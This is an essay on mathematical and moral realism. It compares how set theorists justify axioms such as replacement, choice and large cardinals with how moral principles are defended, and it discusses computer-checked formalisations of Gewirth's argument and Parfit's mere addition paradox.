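Pluralists still have to know which theories are consistent, and pluralism cannot help with that. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency. So we could add the false claim that they are inconsistent without creating a contradiction. A pluralist who says that every consistent theory is equally true would have to accept this enlarged theory too. Clarke-Doane makes an exception to pluralism for arithmetic because there should be a plain fact about whether a computer searching for a proof of 0 = 1 from the standard axioms would ever find one.

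The same point counts against a simpler way of avoiding disputes about axioms. The physicist Carroll, in *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, suggests that a mathematical claim means only that a certain theorem follows from certain axioms. But whether the theorem follows must itself have a single answer. If such answers also depended on a choice of axioms, there would be no plain fact about whether a physical theory contradicts itself or what it predicts.

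### Why moral realists cannot say the same

Silvia Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, accepts that mathematicians disagree about foundations but denies that this helps moral realists. She criticises an argument by David Enoch, who points out that when two people disagree about arithmetic, we assume that at least one of them is mistaken and do not conclude that there are no facts about numbers. Enoch thinks that moral realists can say the same about moral disagreements. Jonas replies that if pluralism is an option, realism about mathematics does not imply that somebody is mistaken, because people who accept different axioms may simply prefer to study different structures.

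Jonas then considers whether moral realists could be pluralists too. Suppose Peter thinks death is the right punishment for people who murder for pleasure, Mary thinks life imprisonment is, and each is right in a different "moral universe". If a moral universe is the set of norms of some culture, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If it is a complete and consistent set of moral facts, realists will say only one such set is correct. Jonas compares our actions in the actual world to the whole numbers, the structure people intend to talk about when they do arithmetic. Rival answers about that structure cannot both be right. In her view, moral disputes arise within such an agreed structure, unlike foundational disputes in mathematics.

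Intuitionists do not accept that every mathematical claim is either true or false. They read "p or q" as meaning that we can prove p or prove q. On that reading, "p or not p" means that we can prove or disprove every claim, which their opponents do not believe either, so the two sides may just be using words differently. But radical intuitionists think the usual reading is illegitimate or even unintelligible, so they would reject the pluralist view that their opponents are right about something else. Jonas answers that pluralism only has to be coherent, not accepted by everyone. Coherence is enough to refute the claim that a realist must think one side is mistaken, but it does not meet Field's challenge, because a possible explanation of our reliability helps only if we have reason to think it is true.

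Her argument about morality also depends on what counts as moral realism. T. M. Scanlon, whom Clarke-Doane discusses, holds roughly that any well-defined and coherent way of talking is true if it doesn't conflict with subjects such as science. By that standard, there could be facts about one kind of goodness that fits utilitarianism and about another that fits Kant. Clarke-Doane is willing to grant this, but he thinks a problem arises when somebody has to act.

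### The new open question

Suppose that a person must decide whether to kill one person to save five, and that she ought to kill the one. Suppose also that there is another property, much like "ought" and just as suitable for guiding praise and blame, which the killing lacks. Clarke-Doane says that she "ought-twin" not to kill the one. She may know both facts and still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought-twin to do.

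G. E. Moore argued that someone could know every descriptive fact about a thing and still wonder whether it was good. Clarke-Doane calls his extension of this idea the new open question, because he thinks there is also a gap between knowing what we ought to do and settling what to do. One version of his argument, from the 2020 chapter, uses a rule of logic:

1. Suppose that knowing you ought to kill the one settles, by itself, whether to do it.
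2. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so knowing something else as well cannot unsettle the question.
3. But you can also know that you ought-twin not to kill the one, and knowing both does not settle whether to do it.
4. So knowing that you ought to do it did not settle the question by itself.

The doubtful step is the second, which treats settling a question like proving a theorem. In ordinary life, new information often reopens a question, but usually by casting doubt on what we believed, and the fact about ought-twin casts no doubt on the fact about ought.

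Two people can adopt different axioms for geometry without settling which are right, but someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five must either do it or not. In his précis, Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective, because we must give each a single answer, but that they "do not answer to the facts", and that we settle them by deciding. He thinks the same is true of questions about what to believe, what is beautiful and what is in our own interest.

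Clarke-Doane takes up a suggestion by Paul Horwich that what matters may be which moral beliefs people hold, rather than which are true. This would explain why moral philosophers keep their views despite disagreeing. If they were trying to discover facts and had too little evidence, we might expect them to agree to suspend judgment, as careful scientists do. They would have no reason to do this if they were disagreeing about how to live. Clarke-Doane suggests that arguments about new axioms for set theory may similarly persist because they are partly about which concept of set to work with.

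### Two tests of the argument

Berry doubts that the question is open. Perhaps someone who says "I ought to do this" but does not intend to do it, and is neither weak-willed nor conflicted, does not fully understand the word "ought". Learning that some alien community guides its actions by ought-twin might lead Anna to reconsider whether to keep her promise. But Berry would say that Anna was then reconsidering whether she ought to keep it, not deciding whether to do what she ought.

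Clarke-Doane's answer to such objections is that if "ought" comes with an intention, the intention may be what ends Anna's deliberation, and an intention is not knowledge. Berry could reply that one judgment can both state a fact and require an intention. In that case, the alien community can have a word with the same feature, and Anna can wonder which of the two words to think with. Neither philosopher can easily persuade the other, because they disagree about whether asking which word to think with is different from asking what she ought to do.

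Berry's other objection is more successful. Clarke-Doane argues that pluralism cannot remove the reliability challenge from practical questions, because we have to take a stand on them. Berry asks why taking a stand would commit us to thinking that our choice fits some independent fact better than the alternatives do. If it doesn't commit us to that, there is no lucky match to explain. A moral pluralist could then answer the reliability challenge and still choose, although pluralism would not determine what to choose.

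Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025) examines the argument from a realist position. He holds that moral talk often expresses truths that do not depend on us, and that we know many of them. He thinks this kind of realism takes little to establish, because any normative word has a corresponding property, much as other words do. Sharon Street had imagined communities whose words for "good" pick out different properties. Williamson says that each community could be speaking the truth about the property its own word picks out.

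Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees with all of this, and says that the communities still disagree about what to do. He then considers how Williamson might close the gap:

- Williamson could say that one community's property is more natural, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods and one word happens to track a chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste.
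- He could deny that there are any twin properties. But people could still ask whether to consult moral properties at all. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that he is drowning and that she can help, and does not also need to know that helping would be good.
- He could say that knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if settling is a relation between facts and decisions, it will have a twin as well, and if it is a commitment, then knowledge alone did not do the settling.

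Sarah McGrath offers what may be the hardest case for Clarke-Doane. If we know what will happen, that surely settles what to expect. He replies that someone who doubts the rules of logic can accept the premises of an argument and still wonder whether to draw its conclusion. This keeps his position consistent, but it means that the gap between knowing the facts and settling what to do or believe exists in every subject. A person who knows that 7 × 17 = 119 could equally wonder whether to believe that 119 is not prime. So the new open question does not reveal a defect unique to moral facts. Realists could reasonably answer that moral knowledge only ever had to tell us what we ought to do, and that someone who has it and still asks what to do wants something that no knowledge provides.

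### What a learner would be learning

Suppose two programs learn ethics from different collections of moral writing, and they give opposite answers when asked whether to kill one person to save five.

If the programs had learned geometry and gave different answers about the angles of a triangle, both could be right, because any consistent set of axioms gives a learner a correct target. But in arithmetic, a program that classifies 119 as prime is wrong whatever its training data contained.

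If Jonas is right about what moral realism requires, ethics is like arithmetic in having one correct set of answers, and at least one of the programs is wrong. Both may be consistent and match their sources perfectly, so checking for consistency or for a match with the sources would not show which program was wrong.

On a view like Scanlon's, both programs may have learned the truth about different kinds of goodness. People who wanted advice would still have to choose between them, and whoever selected the writings has already made part of that choice.

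If Clarke-Doane is right, even giving a program every fact about ought and ought-twin would not settle what to do. The program could still be wrong about whether a child was drowning, or recommend two acts that nobody could do together. A verifier could catch such errors, but it could not certify the final choice, because on this view no fact makes that choice correct.

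## How set theorists defend axioms, compared with how moral principles are defended

If Anna asks why she should have kept her promise, a friend can appeal to a principle about promises. If she asks why she should accept that principle, the friend might derive it from a more general one, but will eventually reach a principle they cannot derive. Mathematicians are in the same position, because proving an axiom would require other axioms.

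Maddy (1988) argues in *Believing the Axioms. I* that the common defence of axioms as obvious fails, because some assumptions that once seemed obvious turned out to be false. One was that every property determines a set containing exactly the things that have it. This is false for the property of being a set that is not a member of itself, because a set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

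Set theorists, the mathematicians who study collections, therefore had to choose their axioms more carefully. Nearly all of mathematics can be translated into set theory, so set theorists' reasons for accepting an axiom are the best available evidence of how mathematicians justify what they cannot prove.

### Believing premises because of their conclusions

Russell's point that axioms are often more doubtful than theorems comes from a 1907 lecture, *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*. According to *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he held that we tend to believe the premises of mathematics "because we can see that their consequences are true". People were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone derived it from axioms. The derivation gave them a reason to trust the axioms, just as a correct prediction gives physicists a reason to trust a law. Russell concluded that mathematicians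 find their premises by essentially the same method as other scientists.

Kurt Gödel agreed, writing in 1944 that later developments had largely justified Russell's comparison of axioms with laws of nature. The notes *The epistemological priority of mathematical principles typically precedes their logical priority* include this remark. In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), Gödel described two ways to support a new axiom. *Intrinsic justification* comes from the concept that the axiom describes, such as the concept of set, while *extrinsic justification* comes from the axiom's consequences.

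Gödel especially valued consequences that he called "verifiable", which mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom, though with more difficulty. He gave the example of the axioms for the real numbers, which some of his contemporaries rejected. Number theorists used real numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers, and later found proofs of some of these theorems without them. Gödel thought that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that we would have to accept it in the way we accept a well-established physical theory, even if nothing in the concept of set required it.

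### Pairing: support from the concept of set

Set theorists now usually picture sets as forming in stages, a view called the *iterative conception* of set. At each stage we form every set whose members appeared at earlier stages. There is no last stage, so no set can contain all the sets that are not members of themselves. This avoids the contradiction that such a set would produce.

The axiom of pairing, according to which for any two things there is a set containing only them, fits this picture easily. If, for example, one thing appears at stage 5 and the other at stage 9, both are available at stage 10, so we can form the set of just those two then.

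Gödel thought the same picture also supports axioms beyond the standard list. If we can always continue forming sets, we can treat everything the standard axioms let us form as one more set and carry on from there. The axiom that such a set exists is the simplest of the *large cardinal axioms*, which state that there are infinite sets too large for their existence to be proved from the standard axioms. Gödel regarded this axiom as a natural continuation of the existing ones.

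Maddy is more cautious about what the picture can justify. People now treat an infinite stage as an obvious part of it. She doubts they would if Georg Cantor, who founded set theory in the nineteenth century, had not gambled on infinite sets and shown how much mathematicians could do with them. Some of what now seems part of the concept of set may be there because the concept was successful.

### Replacement: support from consequences

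Ernst Zermelo's 1908 axioms for set theory did not include the axiom of replacement. They imply that the set of whole numbers exists, along with the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Around 1922 Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem noticed that the axioms do not imply that there is a set whose members are all the sets in this series, although set theorists took such sets for granted. Replacement fills the gap by letting us replace each whole number with a set from the series, 0 with the first, 1 with the second, and so on.

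The iterative conception doesn't clearly support the axiom of replacement. To form the new set, we need a stage that comes after all the stages at which its members are formed, and Maddy points out that we can guarantee such a stage in general only by assuming a version of replacement for the stages themselves. The idea that a collection is safe to treat as a set if it is no larger than a set we already have gives better support. But the philosopher George Boolos thought the real reason for adopting replacement was that it has "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones".

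Even Boolos was uneasy about some of those consequences. Replacement implies that some extremely large sets exist, and Clarke-Doane reports that Boolos wrote of one, which is small by set theorists' standards, that it "probably doesn't exist". Someone who wants replacement for the other sets it provides has to decide whether these larger ones are reason enough to reject it, and proof can only show which sets the axiom implies.

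Mathematicians defended the axiom of choice in both ways. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. Zermelo called it self-evident and cited as evidence that mathematicians had been using it without noticing. Several French mathematicians who criticised the axiom had relied on it themselves. Zermelo also listed theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. Bartel van der Waerden used the axiom in his 1930 textbook *Modern Algebra*, but his Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the second edition in 1937. Other algebraists protested so strongly at what they had lost without it that he restored it in 1950.

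Zermelo's argument makes it hard to separate intrinsic from extrinsic support, since an axiom's widespread use could show that it is obvious or merely that it is useful. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* that the distinction, as people often present it, is neither clear nor precise. Maddy concludes in *Defending the Axioms* (2011) that extrinsic support is what ultimately justifies an axiom, and that intrinsic considerations matter because they tend to lead to fruitful mathematics.

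### A question that the standard axioms leave open

Cantor showed that a line contains more points than there are whole numbers, even though both are infinite. In 1878 he conjectured the *continuum hypothesis*, that every infinite collection of points on a line is as numerous as either the whole numbers or the whole line. Gödel proved in 1938 that the standard axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent.

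Before Cohen's independence proof, Gödel argued that such a proof would not settle the continuum hypothesis. If the axioms describe a definite reality, the hypothesis is true or false in that reality, and the axioms are incomplete. Mathematicians would then need to find and justify a new axiom that decides it.

Proofs for particular kinds of sets may be only weak evidence for the continuum hypothesis. Cantor proved it for closed sets, such as an interval together with its end points, and by 1916 Felix Hausdorff had extended this to the *Borel sets*, which we can build up from closed sets in simple steps. Hausdorff did not think he had come much closer to an answer, since almost all sets of points are not Borel sets. Maddy adds the more serious problem that this method of proof could never cover every case. It works by showing that each uncountable set in question contains a subset of a special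 kind that is as numerous as the whole line, and Felix Bernstein had shown that some uncountable sets contain no such subset.

Gödel suspected that the continuum hypothesis was false because he found some of its consequences very implausible. For example, it implies that there is a set of points as numerous as the whole line in which every part of zero length is countable. Set theorists had proved other strange results without the hypothesis, such as Peano's curve, which fills a square, but he thought these seemed strange only because our everyday idea of a curve differs from the mathematical definition. He also knew of many plausible claims that imply the hypothesis is false and none that imply it is true.

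Other set theorists have not always shared Gödel's sense of what is implausible. In 1938 he suggested the axiom of constructibility, according to which every set can be defined, stage by stage, from sets that came earlier. It settles many open questions, including the continuum hypothesis, which it makes true. By 1944 he had changed his mind, because the axiom restricts sets to a minimum and he now thought that the concept of set called for a maximum. Clarke-Doane points out that Ronald Jensen still finds the axiom very attractive, partly because it is economical, and that Keith Devlin thinks it tends to answer questions correctly. Harvey Friedman says that, unlike some set theorists, he has no direct intuitions about complicated sets of real numbers. These experts agree about what the axiom implies but disagree about whether its implications count against it.

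Hamkins, the pluralist about sets, thinks that no new axiom will settle the continuum hypothesis. From any universe of sets, set theorists can construct others in which the hypothesis is true and others in which it is false. He expects that if someone proposed an axiom that seemed obvious and then proved that it rules the hypothesis out, set theorists would stop finding the axiom obvious, because it would exclude universes that they know well and have no reason to think defective. He thinks a detailed account of where the hypothesis holds and where it fails already answers the question. According to Maddy, Dana Scott, who helped develop Cohen's method, hoped instead that stronger axioms would show these many universes to be parts of a single absolute one.

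### Large cardinals and infinite games

The most impressive case for new axioms concerns a kind of game that Maddy (1988) describes in *Believing the Axioms. II*. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the endless sequence they produce represents a real number. The first player wins if that number belongs to a set of real numbers the players agreed on beforehand. The set is *determined* if one of the players has a strategy that guarantees a win.

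The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not determined, so set theorists proposed only that every *definable* set is determined, including every *projective set*. The projective sets are those we can build from closed sets, in spaces of any number of dimensions, by repeatedly taking a set's complement (everything outside it) or its projection (the shadow it casts on a space with one dimension fewer).

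Mathematicians began asking in the early twentieth century whether every projective set has a well-defined length. Koellner (2011) explains in *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* that the standard axioms cannot answer this question. If all projective sets are determined, they all have a length. The axiom of constructibility implies that some do not. Many set theorists dislike this result because they think a set too irregular to have a length should not have such a simple definition.

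Large cardinal axioms assert that certain enormous sets exist, so they seem to have nothing to do with games. But in the late 1960s Robert Solovay conjectured that they imply that definable sets are determined, and from 1984 Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin proved him right. Two groups of axioms proposed for different reasons turned out to support each other, and Koellner considers this the strongest current example of extrinsic justification. He also explains that intrinsic support may not be enough here, because some philosophers think the concept of set justifies only modest large cardinals, and the ones that give these results are much larger.

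The theory of games also provided a verifiable consequence of the kind Gödel wanted. In 1970 Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove a theorem which implies that all Borel sets are determined. In 1975 he proved that Borel sets are determined from the standard axioms alone. His second proof relied on the axiom of replacement, and Friedman had already shown that any such proof must. This gave replacement a welcome consequence outside set theory, about sets that analysts had studied.

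### Doing the most good as an axiom

Moral philosophers defend their principles in similar ways. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for harm we have done and helping others. He thought these were self-evident, as mathematical axioms are. In his view, not everyone sees at once that they are true, but someone mature enough to think about them properly needs no proof. This is intrinsic support, since anyone who understands what a promise is can see that having made one counts in favour of keeping it. Ross did not think it was self-evident what Anna should do when keeping her promise would mean abandoning a stranger who needed a hospital, because two duties conflict there.

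John Rawls described a different method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgments that we are confident in and that we made under good conditions, such as when we were calm and had nothing to gain. We then look for general principles that would lead to those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we may revise either one, and we continue until they fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. In its wider form, we also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The method relies mostly on extrinsic support, because the judgments a principle explains count in its favor, but its obviousness can count too.

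Clarke-Doane thinks that mathematicians use the same method, and the axiom of replacement fits his description well. We can also try the method on a moral principle that resembles an ambitious axiom: an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good.

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick offered intrinsic support for the principle that we must always bring about the best result. He thought it self-evident that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than another's. Together with the claim that more good is better than less, this seems nearly to imply the principle, but a person could accept both claims and still deny it. Similarly, a person could accept the iterative conception of set without accepting the axiom of replacement.

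The principle also has consequences that nearly everyone accepts. If Anna can rescue either one stranger or five, and nothing else is different, she should rescue the five. The principle also explains why she should usually keep her promises, since people who cannot rely on each other are worse off. But suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The principle seems to imply that the surgeon should kill the patient, and most people think this would be terribly wrong.

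A defender of the principle has several options:

- She could weaken it, perhaps by saying that we should follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them. Zermelo did something similar when he assumed that a property picks out a set only from among the members of a set we already have. Maddy calls the general policy "one step back from disaster".
- She could explain the bad consequence away. In real life the surgeon could never be sure of success or of secrecy, and we may be judging that more familiar case without realising it. Gödel explained away the strangeness of Peano's curve in much the same manner.
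- She could accept that the surgeon should do it and conclude that our judgment about the case is mistaken.

The last option is hard to refute by argument. The principle of doing the most good resembles the axiom of constructibility, because each gives answers to a huge range of questions, and its critics think some of those answers are wrong.

### Consequences that a computer could refute

The parallel with moral principles fails when an axiom has consequences about whole numbers. Gödel pointed out that each of the large cardinal axioms known to him, if consistent, settles some new questions about equations with whole-number solutions. Suppose an axiom implies that a certain equation has no such solution. A computer can search for one by trying one set of numbers after another, and anyone can check a solution it finds by multiplying and adding, which is the closest mathematics comes to observation.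 A solution would refute the axiom, whatever anyone's intuitions about infinite sets.

Whether a theory is consistent is a question about whole numbers, because we can represent every derivation by a number and ask whether any number represents a derivation of 0 = 1. Such a derivation would be finite, so a machine could check it. Mathematicians have rejected seriously proposed axioms after finding that they led to contradictions. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that a large cardinal axiom suggested by William Reinhardt contradicts the axiom of choice.

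A moral principle can contradict itself too, and some principles conflict with each other in particular cases. But the principle that we should cause as much suffering as possible is consistent. We reject it because we think it would be wrong to do what it requires, and that is another moral judgment. We can find out that the surgeon's plan would save only three people, but nothing we can observe or compute shows that the plan would be wrong. Someone can keep a moral principle by giving up the judgment that counts against it, but nobody can keep an axiom by rejecting the arithmetic that counts against it.

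Moral philosophers might look for verifiable consequences of Gödel's kind. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham argued from the happiness of the people affected that men should not be punished for having sex with each other, and most people in his country later agreed. Admirers of his principle count this in its favour. But this agreement consists of more moral judgments, and someone who thought that society had gone wrong would not accept it as confirmation. By contrast, when Martin proved his theorem about games a second time, he used axioms that those who doubted large cardinals already accepted, so they had to accept the theorem.

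### How much the difference covers

Computation can test only some axioms. The continuum hypothesis is beyond its reach, and Koellner's discussion of a result by Steven Orey and Petr Hájek makes it possible to say exactly why. Write T₁ ≤ T₂ if we can translate the sentences of theory T₁ into the language of theory T₂ in a way that turns theorems into theorems. For theories such as standard set theory,

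T₁ ≤ T₂ if and only if T₂ proves every Π⁰₁ sentence that T₁ proves.

A Π⁰₁ sentence is a claim that every whole number passes some mechanical test, such as the claim that an equation has no whole-number solution or that no number represents a derivation of 0 = 1. A single number that fails the test would refute the claim.

We can add either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to the standard axioms, and we can translate each of the two resulting theories into the other. They therefore prove exactly the same Π⁰₁ sentences, so any failed test that counted against one would count equally against the other.

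Large cardinal axioms are more open to refutation by computation, because they imply new Π⁰₁ sentences, including the claim that the standard axioms are consistent. But failing to find a counterexample to these sentences doesn't show that large cardinals exist, since someone who believed only that a large cardinal axiom was consistent would also expect no counterexample.

Koellner distinguishes finding out which theories are consistent from choosing between equally strong theories. Computation helps with consistency, but set theorists choose between equally strong theories by judging which consequences are plausible, as Gödel did with the continuum hypothesis. A moral philosopher can fairly reply that critics who demand a test for moral principles should demand one for these choices too. Nearly all moral disputes are about this kind of choice, since rival moral theories are usually consistent.

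Even without a test, set theorists may have more evidence to draw on. Koellner accepts that people disagree about what is self-evident, but he thinks they agree much more about which of two statements is *more* evident. His example is a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a Hydra that keeps growing new ones. It is a theorem that Hercules always wins, but people who watch a simulation find this hard to believe. The theorem follows from a claim about a certain infinite ordering, and people tend to accept that claim as soon as they understand it. Koellner suggests presenting both statements to someone with no training, to check that mathematicians have not simply learned to find one more evident.

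The equivalent comparison in ethics is between the claim that the surgeon must not kill his patient and the claim that everyone's good matters equally. Some philosophers are surer of the claim about the surgeon. Others, including Peter Singer, trust general principles more than reactions to particular cases, which they suspect come from our evolutionary history or our upbringing. People who disagree about which claim should correct the other can follow Rawls's method carefully and still reach different equilibria. Set theorists face the same difficulty with the axiom of constructibility, since Gödel thought its consequences counted against it and Devlin thinks they count in its favour. Koellner expects that as axioms become stronger, even the most evident claims available will become less secure.

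## What formal logic can check, in mathematics and in moral argument

Set theorists and moral philosophers both have to judge which principles to start from. Once they have chosen, a computer can check whether their conclusions follow, using the same method for both subjects.

### A proof in three lines

Let s(n) be the number after n, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). We can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 from two axioms about addition, x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). We also need a rule that lets us put any number in place of a letter, and another that lets us replace one side of an equation with the other wherever it appears.

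1. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0). This is the axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y), with s(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. s(0) + 0 = s(0). This is the axiom x + 0 = x, with s(0) for x.
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)). This is line 1 with s(0) in place of s(0) + 0, which line 2 allows.

To check the proof, we only have to compare strings of symbols. If line 3 ended in s(0), which would mean that 1 + 1 = 1, the comparison would fail. This takes no understanding of addition, so a short program can do it.

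Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because we have to choose what to write at each line. With only 10 sensible choices per line, there would be 10⁵⁰ ways to write a proof of 50 lines, but someone who has a finished proof needs to check only 50 lines. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, it might search forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell in advance whether such a search will succeed.

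Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so we can rely on a proof without trusting whoever found it. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), which rules out certain symmetries in a family of particle theories, acknowledges the language model Claude's help in generating the code. Readers don't have to trust Claude about whether the theorem follows, because Lean checked every step.

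### What a checked proof guarantees

A system of rules is *sound* if the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the axioms are true and the rules are sound, every line of a proof is true, because each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules. A *model* of the axioms is a structure in which they are all true, so whatever we can derive from the axioms by sound rules is true in all their models.

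Soundness therefore also lets us show that a conclusion does *not* follow, by describing a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Mathematicians used curved surfaces in this way to show that the parallel postulate does not follow from Euclid's other axioms. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses models checked in Lean to show that certain propositions in Spinoza's *Ethics*, which is set out like a geometry textbook, do not follow from certain assumptions.

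In 1931 Gödel found a limit to what any such system can prove. He took consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic and that a program can recognise, and constructed a sentence, G, that is true if and only if no number represents a derivation of G from those axioms. If the axioms implied G, some number would represent the derivation. The axioms are strong enough to confirm any particular calculation, so they would also imply that this number exists. They would then imply both G and its negation, which consistent axioms cannot do. Consistent axioms therefore do not imply G, so no number represents a derivation of G, and G is true. If the axioms are true, they cannot refute G either, because true axioms imply only true sentences. If we add G as a new axiom, we can construct another sentence of the same kind for the longer list.

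So no such list of axioms settles every question about whole numbers, and "true" cannot just mean "provable from these axioms". Some questions will have no proof to check until somebody finds a good reason to accept a new axiom. The theorem does not make any existing proof less reliable.

### The kernel

People who use a proof assistant rarely write out every line. They write short commands called tactics, which run programs that search for the missing steps. These programs can be long and complicated and may contain mistakes, but each has to produce a complete formal proof, which the kernel checks from the beginning. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid one unless the kernel is also faulty, which is rare but has happened in proof assistants.

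Lean's kernel can be small because it checks a proof by checking types. Programmers use types to record what kind of thing a piece of data is, such as a number or a function from numbers to numbers. In Lean, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if p then q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The kernel needs only the rules for types to decide whether an object has the type its author claims.

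Lean lists only its three standard axioms for the physicists' main results: a version of the axiom of choice, the principle that statements which imply each other are equal, and a principle for treating equivalent things as the same. The list contains no physics because the physical assumptions are part of the theorem, which has the form "if these hypotheses hold, then no such symmetry exists".

### A computer checks an argument for human rights

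A theorem in ethics has the same if-then form, and soundness explains why the "if" part must include a moral premise. Suppose our premises describe Anna's broken promise completely without using "wrong" or any other moral word. We can describe two models in which all the premises are true, one where "wrong" applies to what she did and one where it doesn't. By soundness, we can derive neither "Anna did wrong" nor its denial from these premises. We need at least one more premise that connects the facts to right and wrong.

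Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to make this extra premise as hard to reject as possible. He wanted to show that anyone who acts at all must accept what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, according to which every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
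3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

The move from 4 to 5 is controversial. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is quite different from having a right to it.

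*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates the argument into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. Simple logics of obligation give absurd results for duties that arise when we break other duties, such as Anna's duty to apologise if she breaks her promise, so the paper uses a more elaborate logic that avoids this. The paper defines an agent as having a right to something if and only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it.

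They then found that the argument needed premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is possible, and is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be *possible*. Kant's better-known principle, that whatever ought to be the case is possible, was not enough.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible in the actual circumstances.

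With these premises, we can derive 5 from 4. An agent's freedom and well-being are necessarily good for her, so she ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for her to have them, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them. This is what it means for her to have a right to them.

Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found a model with one agent and two possible situations that makes all the axioms true, so they do not contradict each other. This is better evidence of consistency than anyone has for set theory, which has no finite models for a program to inspect.

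Gewirth also claimed that his conclusion was necessary, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could confirm this only in a special sense introduced by the philosopher David Kaplan. In this sense, "I am here now" is necessary because it is true whenever anybody says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Gewirth's conclusion is necessary in the same way, since it is true from the point of view of any agent who asserts it.

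Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor. But MacIntyre's objection now applies to the premise about goodness, which goes from what is good from one agent's point of view to what ought to be the case, with no mention of a point of view. A critic can reject this premise and still accept everything the computer checked.

The premise about interference also fails to match what we ordinarily mean, because it is an equivalence. If an avalanche makes it impossible for a climber to have any freedom or well-being, it follows that some individual has interfered with her. The proof uses this equivalence, so anyone relying on it would need to know whether it would still work with a more careful account of interference. Isabelle cannot detect the problem, because "interferes" in the code means only what the axioms imply about it.

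András Kornai proposed Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for advanced AI because, he argued, a system that recognised itself as an agent could not violate people's rights without contradicting itself. The formalisation suggests that such a system could avoid the contradiction by rejecting the premise about goodness.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) shows the need for a moral premise. It encodes Kant's Formula of Universal Law, according to which we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Nitpick found a model of the underlying logic in which the formula is false, so the formula does not follow from that logic, and the project adds it as an axiom. Nitpick then found a model in which all the axioms, including the formula, are true, so adding it did not create a contradiction.

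### The mere addition paradox

Computers can also find contradictions that people have missed. According to Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, nobody noticed that the axioms of Gödel's argument for the existence of God were inconsistent until an automatic prover found the contradiction in 2013. Dana Scott's slightly different version does not have this problem.

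Derek Parfit discovered a contradiction among ordinary moral beliefs in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we can measure how good each person's life is, with lives above 0 being worth living, and compare three populations:

- A is 10 people at welfare 10.
- A+ is the same as A, with 10 more people at welfare 4.
- B is 20 people at welfare 8.

A+ seems at least as good as A, because the only difference is that more people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, with higher total welfare (160 instead of 140), higher average welfare (8 instead of 7) and perfect equality.

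But B seems worse than A, where everyone has a better life than anyone in B. If we deny this, we can repeat the process by adding 20 people at welfare 4 to B and then leveling everyone to 6.5. The leveling raises both the total and the average. If we continue, we have to conclude that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

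The three claims cannot all be true if "at least as good as" is *transitive*, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z:

1. B is at least as good as A+, since it is better.
2. A+ is at least as good as A.
3. So B is at least as good as A, by transitivity.
4. But B is not at least as good as A, since it is worse.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes such proofs in population ethics as cycles, in which principles require each outcome to be better than the next.

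We can escape the contradiction by giving up any one of the three claims, and there is a transitive ranking that keeps the other two in each case:

| Rank populations by | A | A+ | B | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 140 | 160 | B is worse than A |
| Average welfare | 10 | 7 | 8 | A+ is at least as good as A |
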